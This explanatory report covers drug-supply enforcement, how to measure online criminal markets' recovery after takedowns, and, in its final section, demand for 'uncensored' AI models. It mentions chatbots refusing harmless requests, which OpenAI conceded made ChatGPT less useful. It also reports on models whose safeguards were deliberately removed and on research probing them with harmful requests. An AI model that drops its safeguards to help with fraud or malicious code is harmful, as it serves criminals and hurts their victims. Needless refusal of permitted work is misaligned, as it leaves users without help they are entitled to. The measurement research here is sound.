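Australia's heroin shortage was much deeper and lasted longer. Overdoses fell by as much as 80 percent within three months. In 2002 and 2003, a pure gram still cost $1,500, twice the price before the shortage. Caulkins and Reuter regard border enforcement as the most plausible cause, though other researchers disagree. Smugglers can reach Australia only by sea or air, which gave it an advantage that the United States lacks.

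Even a brief shortage can have lasting benefits. Some users enter treatment when a drug runs short and don't return to their old habits. Most people who ever use a drug first try it within a narrow range of ages, so a shortage during those years may stop some of them from starting. However, researchers have blamed shortages for more needle sharing, which spreads HIV, and for pushing users towards other drugs.

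### The Taliban's opium ban

The largest recent reduction in supply came from the Taliban's ban on poppy cultivation in April 2022. At the time, Afghanistan produced about 80 percent of the world's illicit opium, the raw material for heroin. Figures from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) show that supply collapsed immediately, then partly recovered in 2026.

| Year | Hectares of poppy | Tonnes of opium | Value of harvest |
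|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | 6,200 | about $1,300m |
| 2023 | 10,800 | 333 | about $110m |
| 2024 | 12,800 | 433 | $260m |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 | $134m |
| 2026 | over 43,000 | just under 1,500 | up to $750m |

The areas and tonnages for 2023 to 2025 come from UNODC's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025), and the 2025 value comes from Drink and Drugs News' *Afghan opium cultivation falls by another 20 per cent*. The values for 2022 and 2023 follow from percentages in UNODC's *Afghanistan Drug Insights*, and the 2026 value is the tonnage multiplied by the price.

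The collapse lasted an unprecedented three years. An earlier Taliban ban, in 2000, held for only one. The price of opium, which had been under $100 a kilogram before the ban, averaged about $740 in 2024, but farmers had so little to sell that the harvest was still worth 80 percent less than in 2022. Heroin users kept buying, and traffickers supplied them from stockpiles, so the fall in the harvest's value does not show that demand was elastic. Anyone who had stored opium before the ban could sell it for several times what it had cost, so the ban probably shifted some of the farmers' lost income to traders.

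Users abroad felt the effect later. KabulNow's *UN: Afghanistan Opium Stockpiles Likely to Last Until End of 2026* (2026) reports that the price of pure heroin in 12 destination markets rose from about $250 a gram in 2023 to almost $500 in 2024. Making a gram of heroin takes roughly ten grams of opium, so the higher opium price added only about $6 or $7 to the cost of each gram of heroin. The retail price would have risen by a few percent if dealers had passed on only that added cost, and about sevenfold if it had risen in proportion to the opium price. A shortage differs from an ordinary cost increase because dealers who can't get enough heroin at any cost can charge whatever the most eager buyers will pay.

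No other country has made up for the lost Afghan opium, even though Myanmar produced more than 1,000 tonnes in 2023. Heroin use appears to have fallen, with admissions to treatment for heroin down in 17 of the 19 countries that reported them for 2024. But some users may have switched to synthetic opioids such as fentanyl, which are made without poppies, so the number of people using opioids may not have fallen. UNODC warns that a tighter heroin supply could speed up that switch.

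The high price also rewards anyone who breaks the ban. At $500 a kilogram, an average hectare in 2026 yielded opium worth about $17,000, compared with less than $3,500 at prices before the ban. Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) describes farmers hiding plots in cereal fields or walled compounds and harvesting at staggered times. For *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), Bjelica interviewed farmers who described debts, water shortages and poor returns from legal crops. She also interviewed two Afghans who had gone to grow poppy in Pakistan and Iran, so part of the trade has crossed the border.

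A Taliban official rejected the UN's figures, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026). If they are right, Afghanistan still grows less than a fifth as much opium poppy as it did in 2022, and UNODC considers it too early to call the increase a resurgence, according to ABC News' *UN reports a sharp rise in Afghanistan poppy cultivation* (2026). The ban has also not yet had its full effect on the heroin market. At a briefing in 2026, the United Nations estimated that Afghan stocks would last until the end of the year and predicted a major shortage in 2027. The ban shows that a determined government can cut the supply of a crop for years, but few governments could or should copy the Taliban's methods.

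### Stopping a market before it grows

A drug market can settle at a small size or a large one, partly because of enforcement swamping. Suppose the police can arrest 100 sellers a year. With 200 sellers in the market, each faces a 50 percent chance of arrest, which keeps the price high and discourages buyers. With 2,000 sellers, each faces a 5 percent chance, so the price is lower, more people buy, and all 2,000 have enough business. To restore the original risk, the police would have to arrest 1,000 sellers a year until the market shrank.

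Other forces work in the same direction. When a drug is rare, buyers and sellers have trouble finding each other, and people may think badly of anyone who uses it. When it is common, users know several dealers and their friends can introduce them to more. A tipping point lies between the two stable sizes, and beyond it the market grows by itself. Caulkins and Reuter report that in most mathematical models this point is close to the small market, at perhaps a tenth or a fifth of the large market's size. The market may therefore pass it before the government notices a problem.

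An arrest can also disrupt a market more while the market is growing. Importers and large wholesalers mostly learn the trade from people already in it, so their number may grow more slowly than the number of users. If users double every year and the number of importers grows by 50 percent, each importer must serve a third more users every year. Removing one then limits how fast the drug can spread. In a mature market, the remaining importers can usually carry more. Preventing someone from starting may also keep them from introducing friends to the drug.

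The evidence for this is thin. Methamphetamine was popular in California in 1995 but not in Missouri, where it later became common. Caulkins and Reuter doubt that Missourians had simply liked it less, and think enforcement may have delayed its arrival. Pollack and Reuter point out that chemists develop many attractive new drugs each decade but few reach a mass market. Either early enforcement or fashion could explain this.

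Countries very rarely reverse a mass market. Caulkins and Reuter suggest that the last to do so may have been Communist China, which suppressed its opium market in the 1950s by coercion that no democracy would accept. But they also list four epidemics that stopped growing at about the time of a supply shock, including American cocaine around 1990 and Australian heroin in 2001. The shocks may have stopped the growth, or the epidemics may have been about to end anyway.

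### Deterring and treating buyers

Governments already punish some buyers, but not heavily. Caulkins and Reuter estimate that Americans who use cocaine, heroin or methamphetamine and play no part in selling spend an average of about a day and a half in prison per year of use. Raising that average enough to change behaviour would mean punishing very many people, most of whom harm mainly themselves.

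Making drugs harder to find discourages buyers without imprisoning them. Routine policing may not make drugs harder to find in an established market, where heavy users know several dealers. During severe shortages, including the one in Australia, users reported trouble finding a seller. Supply shocks may therefore raise the total money and effort needed to buy drugs in a way that everyday arrests do not.

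Treatment reduces demand directly, and it matters most for heavy users. In American estimates from 2001, hard-core users accounted for 84 percent of spending on cocaine and 93 percent of spending on heroin. If treatment got one in ten hard-core cocaine users to stop, and they had spent the average amount for that group, sales would fall by about 8 percent. With a price elasticity of −0.5, a government would have to raise the price by 19 percent to get the same reduction, and sellers' revenue would rise by 9 percent instead of falling by 8 percent.

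This calculation assumes that treatment works for those users and that the price stays the same. If sellers cut prices to keep business, other people would buy a little more. But a smaller market leaves fewer sellers for the same number of police, so each seller faces more risk and may charge more. Treatment can therefore make existing enforcement more effective.

Becker and colleagues make a related case for campaigns that discourage drug use. They argue that while a drug is illegal, each person who loses interest in it saves the government money on enforcement. They see much less reason for such campaigns when a drug is legal and the government already taxes it at the right level.

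### Taxing a legal supply instead

A ban raises the price by making suppliers waste resources, whereas a tax can raise it by the same amount and provide revenue for the government. Becker and colleagues argue that a tax on a legal drug could reduce consumption even more than the best-designed ban.

In the example of a $10 dose with $10 of trouble, suppose a legal company could supply the dose for $2 and customers could buy it without trouble or risk. An $18 tax would raise the price to $20, the same as the full price of an illegal dose. People would still buy 1,000 doses a week, but the government would collect $18,000 a week and criminals would have no price advantage.

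A higher tax alone would not reduce consumption. If a legal dose cost $25, customers would go back to illegal sellers, whose full price is still $20. The government would also have to make the illegal dose more expensive by punishing untaxed sellers or their customers. Under a ban, that extra enforcement raises the costs of the whole trade. Under a tax, most customers buy from legal companies, so the police can concentrate on the few remaining illegal sellers, and the threat of punishment keeps others out. A government can then afford to push the price higher than it would under a ban.

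The comparison also depends on how much harm the drug does. Becker and colleagues find that when demand is inelastic, a ban is not worth enforcing unless an additional dose does society more harm than good, counting the user's enjoyment as a good. This holds even if policing is free, because enforcement makes suppliers spend more in total to deliver less. With an elasticity of −0.5, their formula requires even more harm. If a dose costs $10 and is worth $10 to the buyer, it must do more than $20 of harm to others before further enforcement is worthwhile. For someone who thinks users' enjoyment should count for nothing, the threshold is $10. A tax has no such threshold, since production costs fall as people buy less.

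A high tax works only if illegal sellers remain expensive. Under a ban, finding a large quantity of the drug is usually proof of a crime. Once the drug is legal, the police have to prove that nobody paid the tax. The economists Glaeser and Shleifer have used this point to argue for bans, and Becker and colleagues acknowledge their argument. Suppose the added difficulty of proof made illegal buying safer, and the buyer's trouble fell from $10 to $4. An illegal dose would then have a full price of $14, and the government would lose customers to illegal sellers if it charged more than $12 in tax. At a full price of $14, people would buy about 1,430 doses a week, 43 percent more than under the ban.

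Legal industries may also prevent a government from charging a high tax. A company that sells an addictive product profits from heavy users, and it can advertise to attract new users and lobby against taxes. *On Reuter's Contribution to Drug Policy Debate* (Aziani, 2026) summarises research on American cannabis by Caulkins and Reuter, who found that for-profit legalisation led to much greater production, stronger products, lower prices and more use among older users.

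The tax argument's main condition is that the tax keeps the price at least as high as it was under the ban. Legal cannabis in America never met that condition, because prices fell. It therefore doesn't show that a high tax would fail, but it does show that legalisation need not bring one. Legislators who want a tax to reduce consumption would have to set it before a large industry exists to oppose it, or keep profit-seeking companies out of the trade. Legalising cocaine or heroin with too low a tax could increase use a great deal, because a ban raises their prices much further above the cost of legal supply than it does for cannabis.

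## Measuring whether an online criminal market recovers after a takedown

A takedown is the seizure or closure of an online service by police, a court order or a company. Whoever carries it out usually announces how many sites closed, but customers may be buying from another site the next day. Researchers can often check this more easily than in street markets, because online buyers leave reviews, payments and other traces that a computer can collect every week.

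### What a market loses while it recovers

A takedown can reduce an online market's yearly trade even if weekly orders fully recover. Suppose the customers of an online drug market place 1,000 orders a week. The police seize the main site, and orders drop to 400, then rise steadily back to 1,000 over ten weeks. The weekly shortfall shrinks from 600 orders to zero, so it averages 300, and the market loses 3,000 orders in all. That is about 6 percent of the 52,000 orders in a normal year. Four such takedowns a year would remove 12,000 orders, or about 23 percent.

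When recovery is steady, the share of a year's trade that a takedown removes is

Share lost = d × T ÷ 104

where d is the initial drop as a share of sales and T is the number of weeks until recovery. A shallow drop can therefore matter as much as a deep one. If orders fell by only 20 percent but took 30 weeks to recover, the market would also lose 3,000 orders. If they stayed at the lower level for the whole period and then jumped back, the loss would be twice as large.

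The 23 percent figure is based on the assumptions that every takedown works as well as the first and that customers don't place the missing orders elsewhere or make up for them later.

### How to measure the recovery

As with the replacement rate, the analyst first needs a baseline, which is what sales would have been without enforcement. At 1 percent growth a week, the market in the example would have reached about 1,105 orders by the tenth week. A return to 1,000 by then would leave it 9.5 percent below the baseline, and it would never catch up if it then grew at the old rate.

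Researchers mostly use one of two designs to measure recovery. In an interrupted time series, they estimate a market's trend and seasonal pattern, then measure how far sales depart from both after the takedown. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare the change in the targeted market with the change in a similar market that the police left alone. The second design can account for events that affect both markets, but it gives misleading results if customers move from one to the other.

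With a baseline in place, the analyst can measure the initial drop in sales and count the weeks until they recover. It helps to define recovery beforehand, for example as four weeks in a row within 5 percent of the baseline, because a single week of high sales may be chance.

The next step is to look for the missing sales at rival sites. If 300 of the 600 missing weekly orders turn up there, half of the initial drop was displacement. Prices and customers' behaviour help explain the rest. If sales fall without a rise in price, buyers have probably become more afraid of arrest or fraud, or can't find a seller. They may also keep buying, but only from sellers they already trust.

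### What is different online

Online criminals can copy most of what they lose. An operator whose site disappears can quickly put the same software on another server and register a similar address for a few dollars. New competitors can enter almost as quickly. Because customers live all over the world, a rival in a country that ignores foreign police can serve most of them.

Other parts of the business are harder to copy. Sites need hosting and a way to take payments, and customers need a reason to trust a stranger. Booters show how much hosting and payments can matter. A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20. *Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, reports that after PayPal closed accounts linked to these services, only 11 percent of the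 PayPal customers at one large booter, vDOS, switched to Bitcoin. The business probably stayed profitable, though. When the police later closed another booter, Webstresser, several smaller ones apparently failed as well, because they had been paying it to carry out their attacks.

An online drug seller's most valuable possession may be a username with thousands of good reviews. He can keep using it on another site, but the police may be watching it.

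### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

Collier and colleagues estimated how police actions affected the weekly number of attacks between June 2016 and April 2019. They recorded one common type of attack using decoy machines that attackers mistake for equipment they can exploit. After allowing for trend and season, they found five periods with significantly fewer attacks than expected. The last column below multiplies the average drop by its duration.

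| Event | Average drop | Duration | Normal weeks of attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| vDOS sentencing, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Webstresser takedown, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Mirai sentencing and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 addresses, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

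The last three events together removed about seven weeks' worth of attacks in less than a year, or 13 to 14 percent of a year's total. The longest effect came from the owner of HackForums, a large forum, shutting the section where booters advertised. He did so after a phone call with an FBI agent, and the action closed no booters.

The researchers looked for unusual dips in attacks first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks clearly declined in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, presumably in revenge, since Dutch police had led the operation.

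The FBI operation also changed the market's structure by closing two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60 percent of the recovering trade. Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, found that one seized booter had registered a spare address six months before the seizure. Three days after the seizure, that address was among the million most popular websites. They also found a smaller reduction in attacks than Collier and colleagues did, possibly because they studied only October to January and could not allow for the usual rise in attacks over the holidays.

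The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 addresses belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the market's recovery in several ways, with very different results. Of the 48 booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones. The number of attacks worldwide fell by much less and recovered within about six weeks.

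They had four separate sources of data on attacks. The last column here converts the coefficients of their statistical models into percentages.

| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Raw drop | Drop allowing for trend and season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 | 44% | 39% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 | 40,000 | 50% | 43% |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 | 30% | 16% |
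| Booters' own counts | 55 million | 45 million | 18% | 13% |

Even the adjusted figures may be too high. Two of the four sources also show a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. At most, a 43 percent drop for six weeks would equal 2.6 normal weeks of attacks, or 5 percent of a year's total.

The effect was modest partly because the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, escaped both this operation and the next. New small booters also appeared. Many customers already knew where else to go. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited a seized site also visited another one. These customers resemble the cocaine users described earlier, who each knew several dealers, although an internet address is not the same as a person.

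In May 2023 the police seized 13 more addresses. This time all 11 booters returned, with a median delay of 42 hours, and Vu and colleagues found no significant change in attacks. The operators who had stayed in business were presumably the most committed and best prepared. Four takedowns a year are therefore unlikely to remove four times as much trade as the first one did.

The police also tried to reduce demand. British officers set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered, and Vu and colleagues found that forum users were more worried about arrest than they had been five years earlier. There is better evidence on an earlier campaign because its results can be compared with trends in other countries. From December 2017 to June 2018, the British police paid Google to show warnings to people in Britain who searched for booters. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks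 on American targets grew faster than before. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but its effect ended soon after the warnings stopped.

### Darknet drug markets

A darknet market is a website where many independent vendors sell drugs for cryptocurrency. Users can reach it only through software that hides their locations. The site usually holds a buyer's payment until the drugs arrive. Most buyers then leave a review, so researchers use the number of reviews as a measure of sales.

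In May 2014, American police arrested Jeremy Donagal, who sold pills on the online market Silk Road 2 as the "Xanax King". His account made only about 60 sales a week, or 0.3 percent of the site's total. Officers then used his account to catch about 60 of his customers, and the news came out in early June. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (Chan, He and colleagues, 2020) used a difference-in-differences design to study how other vendors reacted, comparing American vendors on Silk Road 2 with non-American vendors on two rival markets, Agora and Evolution, between April and October.

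According to the final estimates, reported in Reason's *The Economics of Prohibition Doom Plans To Reduce Drug Use*, average sales per vendor fell by 39 percent and the number of vendors by 56 percent, which together imply that total sales fell by about 73 percent. Small vendors reacted most, and vendors outside the United States also cut back. The published version, *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2024), adds that the arrest deterred sellers of more dangerous drugs more than other sellers.

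This would be an extraordinarily large effect from arresting one vendor and his associates, but the result covers only one site. If 10 of every 100 orders moved from Silk Road 2 to a rival of the same size, Silk Road 2 would have 90 orders and its rival 110. Comparing the two would show an 18 percent fall, although total sales had not changed. Chan and colleagues tried to prevent this error by excluding vendors who used the same name on both sites, and they saw no surge of newcomers at the rivals. But they could not detect vendors who chose completely new names, and they acknowledge in the final paper that they can't settle whether vendors moved.

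Prices on Silk Road 2 didn't rise, and its larger vendors sold more than before, according to Reason. The arrest therefore seems to have frightened small sellers without creating a shortage. Using data from the same archive, Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets* that sales across five of the largest markets, including Silk Road 2, kept increasing until November 2014 despite the arrest.

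That growth paused in November 2014, when the international police action Operation Onymous closed Silk Road 2 and two of the other four markets. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni tracked prices, vendors and reviews for 41 weeks up to the operation and 21 weeks after it. Sales fell for about nine weeks, even at the two surviving markets, and buyers concentrated their purchases on fewer vendors, but prices hardly changed. Sales had rebounded by early 2015 and soon reached about twice their level before the operation.

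Sales had already been rising quickly, so the doubling does not show that the police helped the market by giving it publicity. The data were also too patchy for a formal statistical test.

Very few vendors seemed to move. Of those who had sold only on the closed markets, 6 percent were selling on the two surviving markets after four weeks and 8 percent after twelve. But the researchers could recognise vendors only by similar names, so the rest may have quit, changed names or moved to smaller sites. Total sales recovered, so other vendors, or the same ones under new names, must have served the customers.

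Markets also close when their operators steal the money they hold for customers, as Evolution's did in 2015. *The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions*, which covers 39 markets, estimates that 627 vendors disappeared after Operation Onymous and 910 after Evolution closed. *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019) finds that closures of either kind affected trading volumes only temporarily.

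In 2017 the police tried to use displacement against the trade. As part of Operation Bayonet, Dutch officers secretly took control of a market named Hansa in June. When the much larger AlphaBay closed in July, its customers looked for a replacement. TalkingDrugs' *Closing dark web marketplaces won't reduce drug use or trafficking* quotes Europol's director as saying that the number of Hansa users rose eightfold. The police collected information on more than 10,000 of them before closing Hansa too.

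In *Lost in the Dream*, Van Wegberg and Verburgh (2018) tracked vendors who then moved to Dream Market, another large site. A vendor has a name and an encryption key, which customers use to check that they are dealing with the same person. The Next Web (2017) reports that 54 percent of the vendors who moved kept both, apparently to preserve their reputations. After the police revealed that they had been running Hansa, many more vendors appeared on Dream Market with no visible past. NL Times' *Dark web bust has drug dealers worried* (2017) reports that, in the same study, 20 percent of those who moved changed their name and 14 percent changed their key. The researchers took this as a sign of panic.

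A vendor who changes his name gains protection from the police but loses his reviews. Operation Bayonet may therefore have made the trade less efficient even where vendors stayed in it. The number of vendors who changed names does not measure how much their sales fell, and a vendor who changed both name and key would look like a newcomer.

### Ransomware after LockBit

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Groups such as LockBit supply it to other criminals, known as affiliates, for a share of the ransoms, so there is a market behind the crime even though the victims aren't willing customers. In February 2024 an international police action, Operation Cronos, seized LockBit's servers. Vu and colleagues mention that the group was back online within a week.

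LockBit's return doesn't show that its business recovered. Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal websites, counted 6,256 organisations that ransomware groups listed as victims in the first half of 2026, up 32 percent (*Global Threat Intelligence Report*, 2026). Qilin listed the most, 901, followed by Akira with 565, and LockBit was not in the top five. Affiliates evidently had other suppliers, although the ranking doesn't show how many of LockBit's affiliates switched to them.

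Payments are a better measure of the trade's size than the number of victims listed by the groups. Groups mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists can grow when fewer victims pay, even if attacks don't increase. For example, if groups listed every victim who refused to pay, 1,000 attacks would produce 500 names when half of the victims paid and 720 when only 28 percent did.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in February 2026 that ransomware victims had paid $820 million in 2025, and that only 28 percent of victims had paid, the lowest share on record. *Ransomware Revenue Declines for Second Year Despite 50% Surge in Attacks* (Bashir, 2026) reports that this total was 8 percent less than in 2024. However, this compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record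 levels* reports that the first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, which rose to $892 million as Chainalysis identified more payments. If the 2025 figure grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million, so payments in 2025 were probably about the same as the year before.

Ransomware income fell in the year of the LockBit operation and has not clearly rebounded since. If the operation caused the fall, its effect has lasted longer than that of the booter takedowns. But there is no untouched market for comparison, and Chainalysis offers other explanations, including that victims have become better at responding to attacks. An organisation that can restore its files from a backup has less reason to pay. If that is the main cause, the decline is equivalent to a fall in demand, and criminals could not reverse it by starting another group.

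Sources disagree on whether the ransoms still being paid have grown. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that Chainalysis's median rose from $12,738 in 2024 to $59,556 in 2025. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations that had suffered attacks, found that the median payment fell. The two cover different victims and periods, so total payments are a better measure of what criminals earn than either median.

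### Common misreadings

Authorities tend to describe a takedown by the size of what they closed. Archetyp, a drug market that European police shut in June 2025, had more than half a million users and 17,000 listings, according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*. *Microsoft Seizes YAM Store and Phishing Kit Domains* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had seized the web addresses of services behind more than a billion malicious messages since January. Such figures show that the targets were worth pursuing, but they don't measure how many users stopped buying or how many fewer malicious messages criminals sent afterwards.

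Counting the remaining sites or listings can also mislead, because their number can recover long before sales do. In the last week of July 2017, just after AlphaBay and Hansa closed, listings at some rival markets rose by nearly 30 percent, yet overall sales seemed to have fallen, according to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*. Vendors can copy their listings to a new site in an afternoon, but buyers may wait to see whether it is safe.

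Private sales cause the opposite error. A vendor who loses his market can sell to his regular customers through an encrypted messaging app, where researchers can't count reviews. In the worked example, if private sales replaced half of the missing orders each week, the true loss would be 1,500 orders, or about 3 percent of a year's trade. Researchers can detect some of these sales from interviews with buyers and from payments to cryptocurrency accounts that the vendor used before. The problem is greatest for products that can be delivered as a file or a login, such as access to an AI service.

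An analyst can also credit a takedown with a decline that had already begun, as many writers did with Prohibition and cirrhosis. If the market of 1,000 orders was already shrinking by 5 percent a week, that trend alone would leave it with about 600 orders after ten weeks. This can happen online too, since several booters closed voluntarily in the weeks before the seizures of December 2022. A few months of earlier data would show a steady trend, but a decline that began only days before the takedown would be much harder to separate from the takedown's effect.

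## Estimating the demand for unrestricted AI

An unrestricted AI service is sold or shared on the promise that it will not refuse requests. Its customers include adults who want erotic fiction, security researchers whose questions look suspicious, and criminals who want help with fraud. Unlike heroin users, who all buy much the same thing, these customers want different things, so a single elasticity for the whole market would mean little. An analyst should estimate each kind of demand separately and ask what those customers would do if a service refused them.

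### Six kinds of demand

The prices per million tokens below are for the text a customer sends. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The substitutes in the last column are plausible, but they have not been measured.

| What customers want | Is it lawful? | What they pay | What they could use instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual and romantic role-play | Usually, if it involves only adults | Nothing to $99.99 a month | Mainstream companion apps, erotic fiction |
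| Privacy | Yes | Nothing, apart from the computer | Paid services that promise to keep no records |
| Freedom from refusals | Usually | Nothing, or about $0.20 per million tokens | Another mainstream chatbot |
| Security research | Yes, with the system owner's permission | Nothing, or $20 per million tokens with vetting | Verified access, ordinary security tools |
| Fraud | No | Nothing, or a fee to a criminal seller | A mainstream chatbot misled about the purpose |
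| Malicious code | Not for attacking other people's systems | Nothing, or a fee to a criminal seller | Ready-made malware, hired programmers |

Much of the supply is lawful too, unlike the supply of heroin. When ChatGPT refuses to write erotica, its developer OpenAI is applying a company rule, and the customer can go to another lawful company. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes one, Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models and advertises some of them as uncensored.

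Role-play seems to be the most common use of paid services. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) identified 52 websites running on models without effective safeguards. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play, 15 general uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 erotic stories, and some offered more than one. However, two of the seven directories searched for the study list only sexual chatbots, so the sample probably exaggerates the share of role-play.

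Free software has a different mix of uses. On GitHub, where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. General chatbots made up 37 percent, security tools and document processors 16 percent each, and sexual role-play and stories only about 6 percent. Programmers can build a plain tool for themselves, but role-play customers may prefer to pay for a website with ready-made characters and voices.

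Some people want privacy or fewer refusals without wanting anything forbidden. Someone drafting a letter about a divorce may prefer a model that runs on his own computer and sends nothing to its developer. A nurse may be tired of having to justify questions about lethal doses. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a public radio report, mentions users who complain that chatbots refuse harmless requests. It also quotes a researcher who thinks the police could use a model without safeguards to simulate terrorist attacks.

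Security researchers have a harder problem because their requests can be identical to a criminal's. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that finding a flaw in software takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that exploits it. A service that judges only the request must either help both the researcher and the criminal or refuse both.

The criminal share of the demand depends heavily on definitions. 10a Labs classified 25 percent of the GitHub applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues had earlier examined 229 applications on the same site and classified only 14, or 6 percent, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or stories, much of which is legal for adults to write and read, although some role-play elsewhere in the study depicted child sexual abuse. Two security professionals checked the smaller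 sample by hand, while 10a Labs used a single pass by an AI model and nobody checked the results. Both studies counted applications, so neither can show what share of users are criminals.

### Why model counts and downloads are poor measures of users

Lin and colleagues tried to count the models without effective safeguards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. By June 2024, the site hosted more than 700,000 language models, too many to test individually. The researchers searched for terms such as "uncensored" and for the names of popular models, which produced 17,104 candidates. They then trained a program to classify each candidate from its description and its links to models and datasets whose status they already knew.

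The program flagged 11,598 models. It was right about 99 percent of the time on models whose status was known. The researchers also sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 flagged models. These models answered an average of 69 percent of the requests without refusing, compared with 23 percent for a group of models with safeguards.

People had downloaded 25 of the flagged models more than a million times each. The most popular, Mistral-7B-v0.1, had almost 20 million downloads, but it is a base model, a general model that developers adapt for their own purposes. Its developer released it without safeguards, so nobody had to remove any. The total includes any downloads by companies building customer-service chatbots as well as any by fraudsters.

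Base models and other ordinary models dominate the downloads. The 11,598 models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million altogether. The ten most popular account for 47 percent of that total. Nine of them are general-purpose or coding models, and the tenth is popular for role-play. Only 8 percent of the flagged models had more than 10,000 downloads.

The number of models is also misleading because about three-quarters of those flagged are compressed copies that run on cheaper computers. 10a Labs counted models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed and found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published by March 2026. Their sum, 11,635, is almost the same as the earlier total, but the two studies used different definitions, so the similarity does not mean that supply had stopped growing.

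Even if people use a model only for forbidden requests, its number of downloads can be very different from its number of users. A test server that downloads the model every night adds 365 downloads a year without adding a user. Someone who tries five versions and keeps one adds five downloads. But a website can download a model once and serve thousands of customers.

Researchers can also look for computers that are running models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries running open-weight models without a platform's safeguards. About 23,000 of them generated most of the activity. This is closer to a measure of use, but some of these machines may run models that themselves refuse harmful requests. The scan also missed computers kept off the public internet, presumably including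 most of those used by people who run models for privacy.

### How many users pay

A service's income is hard to estimate from its user count alone. Lin and colleagues report that Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service, had more than 14,000 active users and that membership started at $19.99 a month. If every user had paid that price, the service would have taken in about $280,000 a month, or $3.4 million a year.

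The 14,000 figure comes from Muah.AI's group on Discord, a chat platform, and includes people who used the service for free. The researchers searched the group's discussions and found 183 accounts that reported paying at some point since September 2023. If all 183 had subscribed at the same time at the lowest price, they would have brought in about $3,700 a month, roughly 1/76 of the estimate based on 14,000 users. The researchers treat 183 as a lower bound on subscribers because many customers would never mention paying.

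Judging by mainstream companion apps, the share of users who pay is probably small. *字节最赚钱的AI，竟然不是豆包？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, still had about 12 million users when it filed for bankruptcy. Its subscription income had peaked at $2.8 million, apparently per month, while its computing at one point cost $10 million a month. If a subscription cost $10 a month, that income came from 280,000 people, or 2.3 percent of the 12 million. At the same rate, Muah.AI would have had about 330 subscribers paying at least $6,500 a month in total. The true share could be several times higher, because a niche service may attract customers who are more willing to pay than those of a mass-market app.

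Maoxiang, a companion app from the Chinese company ByteDance, earns money from small payments. Huxiu reports that a subscription costs 25 yuan a month, about $3.50, and that users can buy virtual currency for as little as 1 yuan. The app has taken in more than $22 million on Apple devices since March 2024, and in most months it had between one and two million active users. Its Apple revenue is therefore less than a dollar per user per month, a figure that excludes Android sales and advertising.

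Some of Muah.AI's customers were also paying for voice calls and access to more powerful models such as GPT-4, which came with its higher tiers at up to $99.99 a month. Most of the 52 websites in the study also offered mainstream models alongside unrestricted ones. The websites' income therefore overstates what people will pay just to avoid refusals.

### Whether lawful supply draws customers away

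A large company that relaxes its rules could take customers from unrestricted services, attract people who had never used such services, or do both. Suppose 1,000 people pay $20 a month for erotic role-play on unrestricted services, and a mainstream chatbot then opens an adult mode. A year later, the adult mode has 10,000 users and the unrestricted services have 600. If nothing else changed and nobody uses both, the unrestricted services have lost 40 percent of their income, while the number of people using AI for erotic role-play has grown from 1,000 to 10,600.

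ChatGPT nearly provided a real test of this demand. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December and conceded that existing restrictions had made it less useful or enjoyable for many people, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*. Researchers could have compared sales of unrestricted services before and after the launch, preferably across countries that got the adult mode at different times.

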